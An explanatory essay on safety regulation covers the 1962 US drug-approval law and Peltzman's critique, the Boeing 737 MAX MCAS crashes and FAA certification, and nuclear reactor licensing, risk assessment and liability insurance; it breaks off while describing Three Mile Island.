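A long approval process harms sick people if it keeps a good drug from them. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this harm in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He found that American firms introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as medicines from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. He estimated from the growth of the drug market that the number would have stayed at about 41 without the 1962 law.

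A fall like that could be good for patients if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had fooled doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned from experience. They hardly dropped. Expert ratings also gave him no firm evidence that the share of ineffective drugs had fallen. He estimated that patients lost benefits worth $300 million to $400 million a year from the missing drugs, that weaker price competition cost another $50 million, and that the savings on ineffective drugs were much smaller. He concluded that, for consumers, the law was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on the $5 billion they spent on medicines each year.

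That estimate leaves out safety, which Peltzman treated separately. Seidman calls the safety analysis highly speculative, since nobody knows how many disasters the law prevented. Peltzman cautiously concluded that the law had so far neither made drugs much safer nor delayed any extraordinary advance. He still thought Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster access to major treatments.

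The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the number of important new drugs had been stable for 22 years. Peltzman answered that the agency's judgement of importance was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a statistically significant change. Senators objected more persuasively that sales are poor evidence of a drug's value because doctors often prescribe badly. Peltzman's method depends on doctors learning from experience, which they can do only if they can see the results. The Vioxx case, thirty years later, supports the senators, because doctors kept writing millions of prescriptions for the drug and its stable sales did not reveal its effect on the heart.

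Senator Gaylord Nelson also challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Britons could get and Americans could not. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, had a list of such drugs. He compared the two countries and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution. The FDA had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and it later sped up its reviews. But practolol, one of the British heart drugs cited in the debate, turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s.

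Regulators have their own reason to be too cautious. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said the agency could find no congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings into approvals were too frequent to count. A patient who dies because a medicine has not been approved is as hard to identify as one whose heart attack Vioxx caused.

Later research mostly supports faster reviews. A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees and set targets for how quickly it reviewed drugs. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that this law and its successors benefited consumers by $5 billion to $19 billion. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, cites research that found faster reviews reduced safety only minimally, and argues that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Faster reviews may still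 reduce safety somewhat, because in the study that Brennan describes, drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline were more likely to need a safety action later. This research doesn't support returning to the rules of 1937, since even the vaccines went through large trials before approval.

Delaying a medicine's sale is hardest to defend when there is little left to learn about it. In 2015 the median wait for approval of a generic drug, a copy of a medicine that patients had already used for years, was 42 months. A new compound's worst effects, however, may be ones that no patient or doctor could trace to it. Most medicines would belong with household appliances if they were grouped only by how many people one failure injures, but they need approval before sale because their failures can stay hidden while more people take them.

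## Airliners: the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and grounding

Airliners, like medicines, need approval before sale, but their worst failures are much easier to notice. A crash is known the same day, and the flight recorders usually show investigators what the aircraft was doing. Regulators can therefore correct a bad design after an accident, as long as they are willing to ground the aircraft. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, knew within ten days which system needed a redesign. It let the MAX keep flying, and another one crashed less than five months after the first.

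### One failure in a billion flight hours

The FAA classifies failures of an aircraft's systems by the harm they could do, and requires the worse ones to be rarer. A "major" failure, which significantly cuts safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines this as a failure that nobody expects to happen during the working life of every aircraft of that type, which means about once in a billion flight hours or less often.

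The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to British regulators certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and guessed that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one in 10 million hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion hours for each. Because the standard applies to each kind of failure separately, an aircraft that meets it can still crash more often than once in a billion hours.

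No test programme can show directly that a design meets this standard. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours, and even a clean record over that time would leave some doubt. When Boeing redesigned the MAX's flight controls after the crashes, it ran just over 4,000 hours of flight and simulator tests, according to FAA (2020). Engineers cannot test every situation instead, because linked computer systems can be in too many states to list.

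Engineers therefore rely on analysis and redundancy. Suppose a part fails once in 100,000 hours, which is often enough to measure. If an aircraft carries two of them and needs only one, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation holds only if the two parts fail independently, so engineers also have to look for events that could disable both, such as a fire, a lightning strike or a maintenance error. Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of reactor accidents in a similar way.

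With rare exceptions, the FAA does not let a manufacturer argue that a single failure is too unlikely to need a backup. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance in force when it certified the MAX, the agency already told manufacturers to assume that single failures would happen and to design aircraft that could survive them.

Pilots can serve as the backup, but safety then depends on how reliably they react. If a part fails once in 100,000 hours and one crew in a hundred cannot cope, the aircraft will crash once in 10 million hours, a hundred times more often than the standard allows.

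### A flight control that relied on one sensor

The MAX was an update of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger engines made it handle differently when the nose was high, and Boeing wanted it to feel like the older 737s so that airlines could spend less on training. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors to measure that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

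A single false reading could therefore make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight. Pilots could counter this with a switch, but when they released it, MCAS reset and pushed again five seconds later. Each push moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position. After several pushes, the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, in normal flight as "major", which allowed the system to rely on a single sensor. The classification assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within about a second and respond within another three. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA, according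 to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

The analysis had other gaps. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during flight testing, but its hazard table still described the earlier limits. Its engineers recognized that one sensor could give a false reading but left this out of their assessment of failures. They also judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single activation.

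The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing. American law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, and the FAA relied largely on such employees at Boeing to review the safety assessment of MCAS. Boeing's engineers knew the design better than an outside inspector could, which is a good reason to involve them, but they were judging their own employer's work. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the five main factors investigators identified.

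After the first crash, Boeing reviewed all this and concluded that it had broken no rules, and the FAA reached the same conclusion in early 2019. The committee's report treats these conclusions as evidence that the rules themselves were inadequate. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's evidence on this point, however, came from Boeing and the FAA.

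### Two crashes in five months

On October 28, 2018, a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air flew to Jakarta with a replacement sensor that a repair company had calibrated wrongly. MCAS kept pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit realised what was happening and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. Safety specialists call such an event a precursor, a fault or near miss that could have led to a serious accident but did not. The captain listed several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches that had stopped it.

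The next morning a new crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew did not know the system existed. It activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died, and a diver later died while recovering bodies.

On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved by itself. This was a temporary measure while Boeing changed the software. Later that month, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the work would take "maybe six weeks-ish".

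On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, and its left sensor began giving false readings. MCAS activated four times. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the deaths on the two flights to 346.

### The forecast of fifteen more crashes

In an analysis dated December 3, 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA projected that the MAX would have more than 15 further fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that this projection already took the emergency directive into account.

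The FAA assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and, according to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), that 99 crews in 100 would react correctly within ten seconds. The committee's report gives the fleet's lifetime as 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45 years and a more exact forecast of 15.4 crashes. The table converts that forecast into rates. Its last column is based on 3,000 flight hours per aircraft per year, which is plausible for a busy short-haul jet.

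| Life of the fleet | Crashes per year | Time between crashes | Crashes per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.51 | 23 months | 36 |
| 45 years | 0.34 | 35 months | 24 |

On either assumption, this one fault was at least 20 times more likely to destroy an aircraft than the certification standard allowed.

But the yearly rates apply to a full fleet, and fewer than 400 aircraft were flying. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. For 400 aircraft over eight months, the 30-year figures imply about a 3% chance of another crash. A regulator could consider that risk low enough to wait for the new software, especially after warning the pilots.

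The FAA defended its decision on slightly different grounds. In written answers to the U.S. House of Representatives, it called the analysis one tool among several and pointed out that the agency had issued the directive and begun work on a permanent fix before the analysis was finished. Ali Bahrami, its top safety official, told the committee's staff that pilots were part of the system and the FAA relied on them. On February 14, 2019, he and other officials told two congressmen that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

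The analysis's weak point was its assumption that only one crew in a hundred would fail to handle a false activation. Investigators describe three crews who faced one. Two crashed, and the third had help from an extra pilot. If half of all crews had failed, the expected number of crashes before July would have been about 1.4 instead of 0.03. Three crews are far too few to give a reliable rate, but by December there had already been one crash and one narrow escape. Even if the FAA's estimate of 0.03 crashes was right, waiting meant an expected loss of about five lives, because the analysis assumed nearly 190 deaths per crash.

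It is still unclear who at the FAA weighed these numbers. The agency gave the committee the analysis but would not say which senior officials had known about it. Congress later ordered an independent review of the method by the National Academies of Sciences. The FAA declined to discuss the 2018 analysis with the reviewers, who made 13 recommendations to improve the process, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

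### Grounding as a recall

The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, three days after the second crash. AirInsight notes that the agency was among the last regulators to do so. It had waited for satellite tracking data, which suggested a link with the Lion Air flight, and for wreckage showing that the aircraft had been configured so that MCAS could activate. Airlines worldwide stopped carrying passengers on the MAX fleet, which had reached 387 aircraft.

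Few recalls work as well as the grounding of the MAX. Aviation authorities could stop the aircraft within days because every airliner has a registration and an operator, the operator needs permission to fly it, and an airline cannot secretly run a passenger service with a banned aircraft. Owners of Gree's dehumidifiers could ignore the recall notice in private, and they kept using the machines for years afterward. The Food and Drug Administration needed almost its whole field force to find the bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide.

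Grounding was also useful because each accident was limited. A crash kills the people on board and sometimes people on the ground. The FAA's analysis added five deaths on the ground for every hundred on board. One crash does not cause other aircraft to crash, so grounding the fleet prevents all later deaths. Boeing could also pay for the damage. It survived losses that Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, puts in the billions of dollars.

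The repair took much longer than six weeks. The FAA cleared the design to fly again on November 18, 2020, after its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. This time the agency decided for itself whether each change to MCAS met the rules. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it leaves the pilots enough control to keep the nose up. The review also found a rare flight-computer fault that would have required the crew to react quickly, so Boeing added a monitor to detect it.

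The FAA waited for a second crash before grounding the 737 MAX, and the four-month delay led to 157 deaths. The airlines and Boeing still had to pay for a grounding, and they had far more aircraft to store and repair in March than in October because Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more between the crashes.

Regulators cannot ground every type of aircraft after every crash, since many crashes have nothing to do with the design and a grounding disrupts travel for many people. This is a good reason to wait a few days for evidence, but a poor defence of what the FAA did after November 7. Stephen Dickson, who became the agency's administrator after the crashes, told the House in 2019 that the FAA had not really known the root cause when it analysed the risk. But he later acknowledged in written answers that it had known a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, and that by the date of the directive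 it had decided Boeing must change the design.

### Changes to certification since 2020

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS to the FAA. The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked assumptions about how pilots will respond. It also has more say over which company employees act on its behalf.

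In August 2024 the FAA changed its rule on system failures. The old rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, required catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, but the ban on single points of failure appeared only in guidance. The new rule includes the ban. The accompanying FAA guidance also puts more emphasis on documenting how systems can fail and how quickly pilots respond.

By then the FAA had reacted faster to another fault. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. It later limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month.

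The FAA has since returned some of the final safety certification of individual MAX aircraft to Boeing. Boeing's employees used to issue these certificates on the FAA's behalf, until the FAA took over in 2019. In September 2025 it let them issue some of the certificates again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks.

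## Nuclear reactors: how regulators try to prevent the first accident

A grounded airliner cannot crash, but a nuclear reactor stays dangerous for some time after its operators shut it down. A reactor gets its energy by splitting uranium atoms. Control rods can stop the splitting within seconds, but the fragments are radioactive and keep producing heat as they decay.

A large reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat to generate 1,000 megawatts of electricity. Just after shutdown, radioactive decay in the fuel still produces about 6% of that heat, or 180 megawatts. A day later it has fallen to roughly 15 megawatts, still enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. If the pumps stop and nobody replaces the water, the fuel heats up until it melts. An order to shut down a faulty reactor therefore protects people only if the cooling keeps working.

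Radioactive material that escapes from melted fuel into the air cannot be recalled. Authorities can move people away, ban the sale of local milk and scrape up soil, but they cannot collect all the material the wind has spread. Radioactive iodine decays within months, but caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity, so the harm would continue for decades after the reactor had stopped. According to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the worst accident might force people to leave 290 square miles, and a much larger area could need decontamination.

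### Permission to build and permission to run

Nearly all the reactors now running in the United States went through two licensing steps. The company first applied for a construction permit, submitting a preliminary design and an analysis of the site. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or its predecessor reviewed the application, an independent committee of engineers and scientists gave an opinion, and a licensing board held a public hearing. When the plant was nearly finished, the company submitted the final design and applied for an operating licence, which it needed before it could load fuel.

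This procedure allowed a company to spend billions of dollars on a plant before knowing whether it would be allowed to operate it. Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for a combined licence, which settles most design questions before construction starts. The NRC then checks that the finished plant matches the approved design. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, were licensed this way. Reforms in 2025 and 2026 are changing the procedure again.

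By law, a plant must give the public "adequate protection", a phrase that Congress used in 1954 and left the regulator to define. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* quotes a 1956 letter to Congress in which the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, set out three tasks. Engineers had to recognise every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, make such accidents acceptably improbable, and protect the public if one happened anyway. Nobody could yet calculate the probabilities, so regulators chose a set of severe accidents and required designers to show, using pessimistic assumptions, that the plant could survive each one.

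A reactor must be designed to withstand certain accidents, which engineers call design-basis accidents. One is a break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water. The water is at 50 to 100 times the pressure in a car tyre, so a large part of it would flash to steam and blow out through the hole. Losing the water would stop the chain reaction, but heat from radioactive decay could still melt the fuel unless emergency pumps refilled the reactor. An applicant for a reactor licence must show by calculation that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F and that the building could withstand the steam.

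The single-failure rule makes this test harder to pass. The applicant must assume that one component of the emergency system fails when the plant needs it, and that the electricity grid is down. Even if one pump can deliver enough water, the plant needs at least two, with separate generators and cables. The 737 MAX's flight-control software, which relied on one sensor, would not have met a rule like this.

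Under NRC rules, several failures with the same cause count as a single failure. A design that puts the cables for both pumps in one tray, where a fire could burn them all, does not comply. But the applicant does not have to assume two unrelated failures at once, such as a pump that will not start and a valve that sticks elsewhere in the emergency system.

### Defence in depth

Regulators also require several layers of protection in case the analysis missed something, so that a failure in one layer need not harm the public. They call this defence in depth.

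| Layer | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Ceramic fuel pellets in sealed metal tubes | Escape of radioactive material into the cooling water |
| Steel reactor vessel and pipes | Loss of the cooling water, and escape of anything that leaks from the tubes |
| Shutdown and emergency cooling systems | Melting of the fuel after a fault or a broken pipe |
| Containment building, with sprays and filters | Escape of radioactive material into the air if the fuel melts |
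| A site away from large cities | Exposure of a large population if the containment fails |
| Emergency plans | Exposure of neighbours who could shelter or leave in time |

Some of these layers mainly delay the release of radioactive material. The NRC's study predicted that a fully molten core would eventually melt through the concrete floor of the containment. By then, much of the radioactive material would have settled on surfaces inside the building, and the soil below would trap most of the rest, so far less would escape than if the containment burst early.

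Six layers protect a plant much less than they appear to if one event can defeat several of them. For example, losing all electricity could stop both the pumps that cool the fuel and the sprays that clean the air in the containment.

### Estimating the chance of a meltdown

A plant that can survive its design-basis accidents may still have a high chance of suffering a worse one. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate that chance. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, the Commission adviser who discussed the project with Rasmussen, was persuaded by Rasmussen's approach but troubled about attempting it. The work took three years, 60 people and about $4 million.

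Rasmussen's team could not estimate the meltdown rate by counting accidents, because American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the usual statistical test, a clean record of that length rules out only rates higher than about one meltdown in 67 reactor-years.

The team instead used a method now called probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the probability of a rare accident from the probabilities of more common failures. An analyst starts with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and draws an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system then works or fails. To estimate how often a system fails, the analyst draws a fault tree, which traces the failure back to pumps, valves, operators' mistakes and maintenance errors. Engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, even if the whole system has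 never failed.

Suppose that a plant loses power from the grid once in ten years, and that either of two cooling systems can then protect the fuel. Each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of damage to the fuel is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Now suppose that once in 1,000 attempts a common cause, such as a fire or a flood, disables both systems together. The chance becomes

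0.1 × (0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01) = 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,000

The common cause is ten times rarer than the failure of either system alone, yet it makes the accident eleven times as likely. Adding a third cooling system of the same kind would hardly help. It would cut the risk to 1 in 10 million if the failures were independent, but if the common cause disabled all three systems, the risk would stay at about 1 in 10,000. The hardest part of the method is estimating the probability of the common cause, because there is usually very little data on it.

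Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 years. With the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980, the chance of a meltdown somewhere in the country would be 1 in 200 each year. The team estimated that the most likely meltdown would kill nobody and do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant, but its highest estimates were 3,300 early deaths and $14 billion of property damage.

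These losses are heavy-tailed. The team estimated that each reactor had a 1 in a million chance per year of an accident that did about $1 billion of damage, which meant that one meltdown in 50 would be that severe. Such accidents add $20 million to the average cost of a meltdown, over 20 times the cost of the most likely meltdown.

### The dispute over the 1975 figures

Rasmussen's team gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction, so the true rate might be anywhere from one meltdown in 4,000 reactor-years to one in 100,000. In 1977 the NRC asked a group of outside experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis to check the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated", although they could not say by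 how much.

The review group's reasons were mostly practical. The team often had little data, had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others, and had treated failures with a common cause inadequately. The review group did not claim that the estimate was too low, because other errors had raised it, particularly the little credit the team gave to operators' ability to improvise in an emergency.

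A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 illustrated both kinds of error. A worker started it by accident, and it disabled several safety systems that should have been independent. The builders had broken the rules on keeping cables apart. At the worst point, five and a half hours into the fire, the only pump still supplying water to the reactor was one meant for the control rods, and it was too small to suffice for long. Workers repaired the valves in time. The 1975 study had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents, but it also had not allowed for the kind of improvisation that saved the reactor.

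The study's analysis of Browns Ferry also shows how a precise figure can mislead. Four relief valves failed after five and a half hours because their shared air supply ran out. The analysts instead assumed that such valves fail at random, after five and a half hours on average, and calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues point out that, by the same reasoning, a car that travels 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of travelling 500 on the next one.

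From the industry side, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's estimates were most likely too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. Rasmussen seems to have accepted the main criticism, since Lewis said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, the NRC announced in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, that it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable.

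The review group wanted the NRC to use the method more widely, and the agency eventually did. In the mid-1980s it decided that licence reviews for plants then under construction did not need to routinely include a search for severe-accident weaknesses. But in 1988 it asked every operator to carry out such a search, and by 1995 most had done so using risk assessments of varying quality.

Probabilistic risk assessments are better for comparing risks within a plant than for estimating its total risk. An engineer who finds that one valve appears in half the accident sequences has good reason to improve it, even if all the probabilities are too low by the same factor. The total is less trustworthy because it depends on every estimate and leaves out any accident that nobody thought of. Frank von Hippel, a physicist in the review group, doubted that analysts could ever show with high confidence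 that the meltdown rate was much lower than the upper limit set by the operating record alone.

### How safe is safe enough?

In 1986 the NRC adopted two safety goals for nuclear power. The first is that people who live near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health. The second is that the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than the risk from other ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

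The NRC said that for an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of being killed in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. When Rasmussen's team did its work, about one American in 1,600 died in an accident each year, so the first limit would then have been about 1 in 1.6 million a year.

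Checking a plant against these limits is laborious, because an analyst has to model the weather, the evacuation and the effects of radiation as well as the reactor. The NRC therefore uses two simpler working limits:

- The core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance that a reactor's fuel overheats and is damaged, should be below 1 in 10,000.
- The yearly chance of a large early release, one that escapes before the people nearby can leave and could make them ill or kill them quickly, should be below 1 in 100,000.

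To meet the second limit, a plant that only just met the first would need to prevent a large early release in nine out of ten cases of core damage. The second limit replaced a stricter one, proposed by the NRC in 1986, that any large release should be rarer than 1 in a million per year. NRC staff spent years trying to define "large", but found that any definition would make the limit far stricter than the health goals, and gave up in 1993.

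The world has a little over 400 power reactors. If 400 reactors each had a core damage frequency of exactly 1 in 10,000, the expected number of accidents would be

400 × 1/10,000 = 0.04 a year, or one in 25 years

If 400 reactors just met the limit for large early releases, one such release would occur about every 250 years. Other countries set their own limits, and the American figure is meant as a ceiling. For its new designs, the American industry adopted a core-damage target of 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, or one accident in 250 years for 400 reactors. But all these frequencies are calculated and have the uncertainty that Lewis and colleagues described. If the true frequency were five times the calculated one, 400 reactors that seemed just to meet the NRC's core-damage limit would have a core-damage accident about every five years.

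The limit is fairly strict compared with the one for aircraft. One accident in 10,000 years is one in about 88 million hours of operation, whereas Concorde's regulators allowed one catastrophic system failure in 10 million flight hours. The accidents are not quite equivalent, since most core damage would kill nobody and a catastrophic failure in the air usually kills everyone on board.

None of these limits is a condition of a licence. The NRC presumes that a plant is safe enough if it complies with the regulations, and uses the goals mainly to judge whether the regulations are adequate. But according to NRC's history, if a plant is above either limit, the agency expects that any licence change its operator proposes will not increase the risk.

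The NRC also uses the limits to help decide when it can make existing plants add equipment. If the equipment isn't needed for adequate protection, the agency must show that it would make the public substantially safer and that the gain justifies the cost. A change that lowers a plant's core damage frequency by at least 1 in 10,000 clearly counts as substantial. If a plant's frequency is already below that limit, no change can lower it by that much, so the NRC has to justify new equipment on other grounds.

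The 1986 goals cover deaths but not contaminated land, which is a large omission. If everyone left in time, an accident could make a town uninhabitable for decades without breaching either health limit. NRC staff acknowledged in 1997 that the Chernobyl accident had shown how serious contamination could be, but in 2000 they advised against a numerical goal because they could not predict it well enough. After Fukushima, a majority of the NRC's advisory committee wanted to explore a change. In 2013 the Commission chose instead to update its cost-benefit guidance, and said that economic losses should not have the same regulatory standing as public health. As of August 2025, it had not changed the 1986 policy.

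### Learning from accidents that did not happen

Recalls rely on failures to reveal faults, but an industry that has one core-damage accident in 25 years cannot wait for several before it corrects a fault. Lewis and colleagues suggested learning from events that fall short of an accident. They considered an accident that needs three independent failures, each with a chance of 1 in 100. For every complete accident, the first two failures would happen together about 100 times, and the first alone about 10,000 times. Collecting records of these events would therefore give operators many warnings.

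The NRC set up its accident-precursor programme in 1979 in response to their report. Its staff read inspection reports and the event reports that operators must file, and pick out events that could have led to severe core damage if more equipment had failed. They then put the failures that occurred into a risk model of the plant and calculate how close it came to such damage.

If an initiating event has occurred, such as a loss of grid power, regulators calculate the chance that it would have led to core damage. If a safety system was merely broken for a time, they calculate how much that raised the chance of core damage over the period. They classify either case as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million.

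For example, suppose one of the two cooling systems in the plant described earlier was broken for six months and nobody noticed. Ignoring common causes, the chance of core damage over those months would normally have been 1 in 200,000. With only one working system, it was 1 in 2,000, or 100 times higher, even though nothing visible happened.

The most serious precursors, called "significant", are events with an estimated chance of at least 1 in 1,000 of leading to core damage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's target was no more than one a year nationwide (NRC, 1999).

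A serious safety problem came to light at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio after it shut down to refuel on February 16, 2002. The operator, FirstEnergy, inspected the nozzles through which the control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. It found cracks in three of them that had let cooling water leak out, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Cracked nozzles lead to corrosion*. The water contained boric acid, which had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel. Only the vessel's stainless-steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, was holding back the pressure.

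If the lining had burst, the plant would have immediately needed its emergency cooling, which also had faults. NRC (2004) assessed the vessel damage together with design problems in certain high-pressure pumps and in the sump from which pumps recirculate spilled water. Its analysts estimated that the plant had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage in the year before the discovery, 60 times the working limit of 1 in 10,000.

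Nobody outside the plant was hurt, so a regulator who counted only injuries would have found nothing to correct. The NRC kept Davis-Besse shut for two years. The precursor programme did not find the hole, and it measured the danger more than two years after the discovery. The NRC's alarm over cracks at other plants in 2001 led to the inspection that found it. The agency had drafted an order to make Davis-Besse shut down and inspect by the end of that year, but then let it run until February 2002.

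The NRC also depended on what the operator told it, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission had with Gree. In 2006 the FirstEnergy subsidiary that ran the plant accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about earlier inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million. Resident inspectors, compulsory reports and a licence that the agency can suspend make a fault harder to hide at a reactor than in a dehumidifier, but they did not reveal this one for years.

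### Insurance for harm that no operator could pay for

In 1957 private companies were reluctant to build reactors because a single accident might bankrupt them, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. It requires reactor owners to carry insurance and limits how much they can be made to pay the public. Congress has extended the law several times, and it now runs until the end of 2065.

Each reactor site carries private insurance as a first layer of cover. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the owners of all large power reactors share the excess equally, wherever the accident happened (Congressional Research Service, 2025). They pay nothing into this second layer in advance. The amounts below come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

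| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The site's insurers | $500 million |
| Shared payments after an accident | Owners of the 95 reactors in the scheme | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all |
| Surcharge, if a court finds that claims may exceed both layers | The same owners | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in all |

The total is a little over $16 billion. That is also roughly the limit of the industry's liability, because the law ties the limit to the maximum insurance available.

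The insurance scheme is far better for victims than suing a bankrupt company. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and some families later returned what they had not spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Ordinary household policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, so many victims would have had no insurance without the scheme.

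The scheme does much less to make an operator careful. Suppose a company with one reactor causes $10 billion of harm. Its insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The company at fault pays 1% of the harm, the same as every other company with one reactor. This resembles Shavell's judgment-proof problem, except that here the law limits what the injurer pays.

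Owners have other reasons to avoid a meltdown. It would destroy a plant worth billions of dollars, and the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance at each site for stabilising and cleaning up the plant. The shared insurance layer also gives every operator a financial interest in how well the others run their reactors. But these incentives do not grow with the harm to the public. The owner loses its reactor whether the containment holds or the meltdown contaminates a city, so it has too little reason to spend money on preventing the worse outcome. Licensing therefore has to require a strong containment, a suitable site and an emergency plan, whether or not they would pay for themselves.

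If the harm exceeded about $16 billion, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more disaster relief. The Act does not set the amount of that relief in advance.

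## Nuclear reactors: the accident record and the cost of prevention

Since Rasmussen's team published its estimates in 1975, three accidents have melted the cores of large commercial reactors: at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Each accident involved a weakness that had been found beforehand but not corrected.

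### Three accidents

At Three Mile Island, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped early on March 28, 1979. The reactor shut down, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control-room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators wrongly concluded that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps, which were working properly. About half the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The single-failure rule had given the plant enough pumps, but it did not protect against operators who misread a small leak and turned the pumps down.

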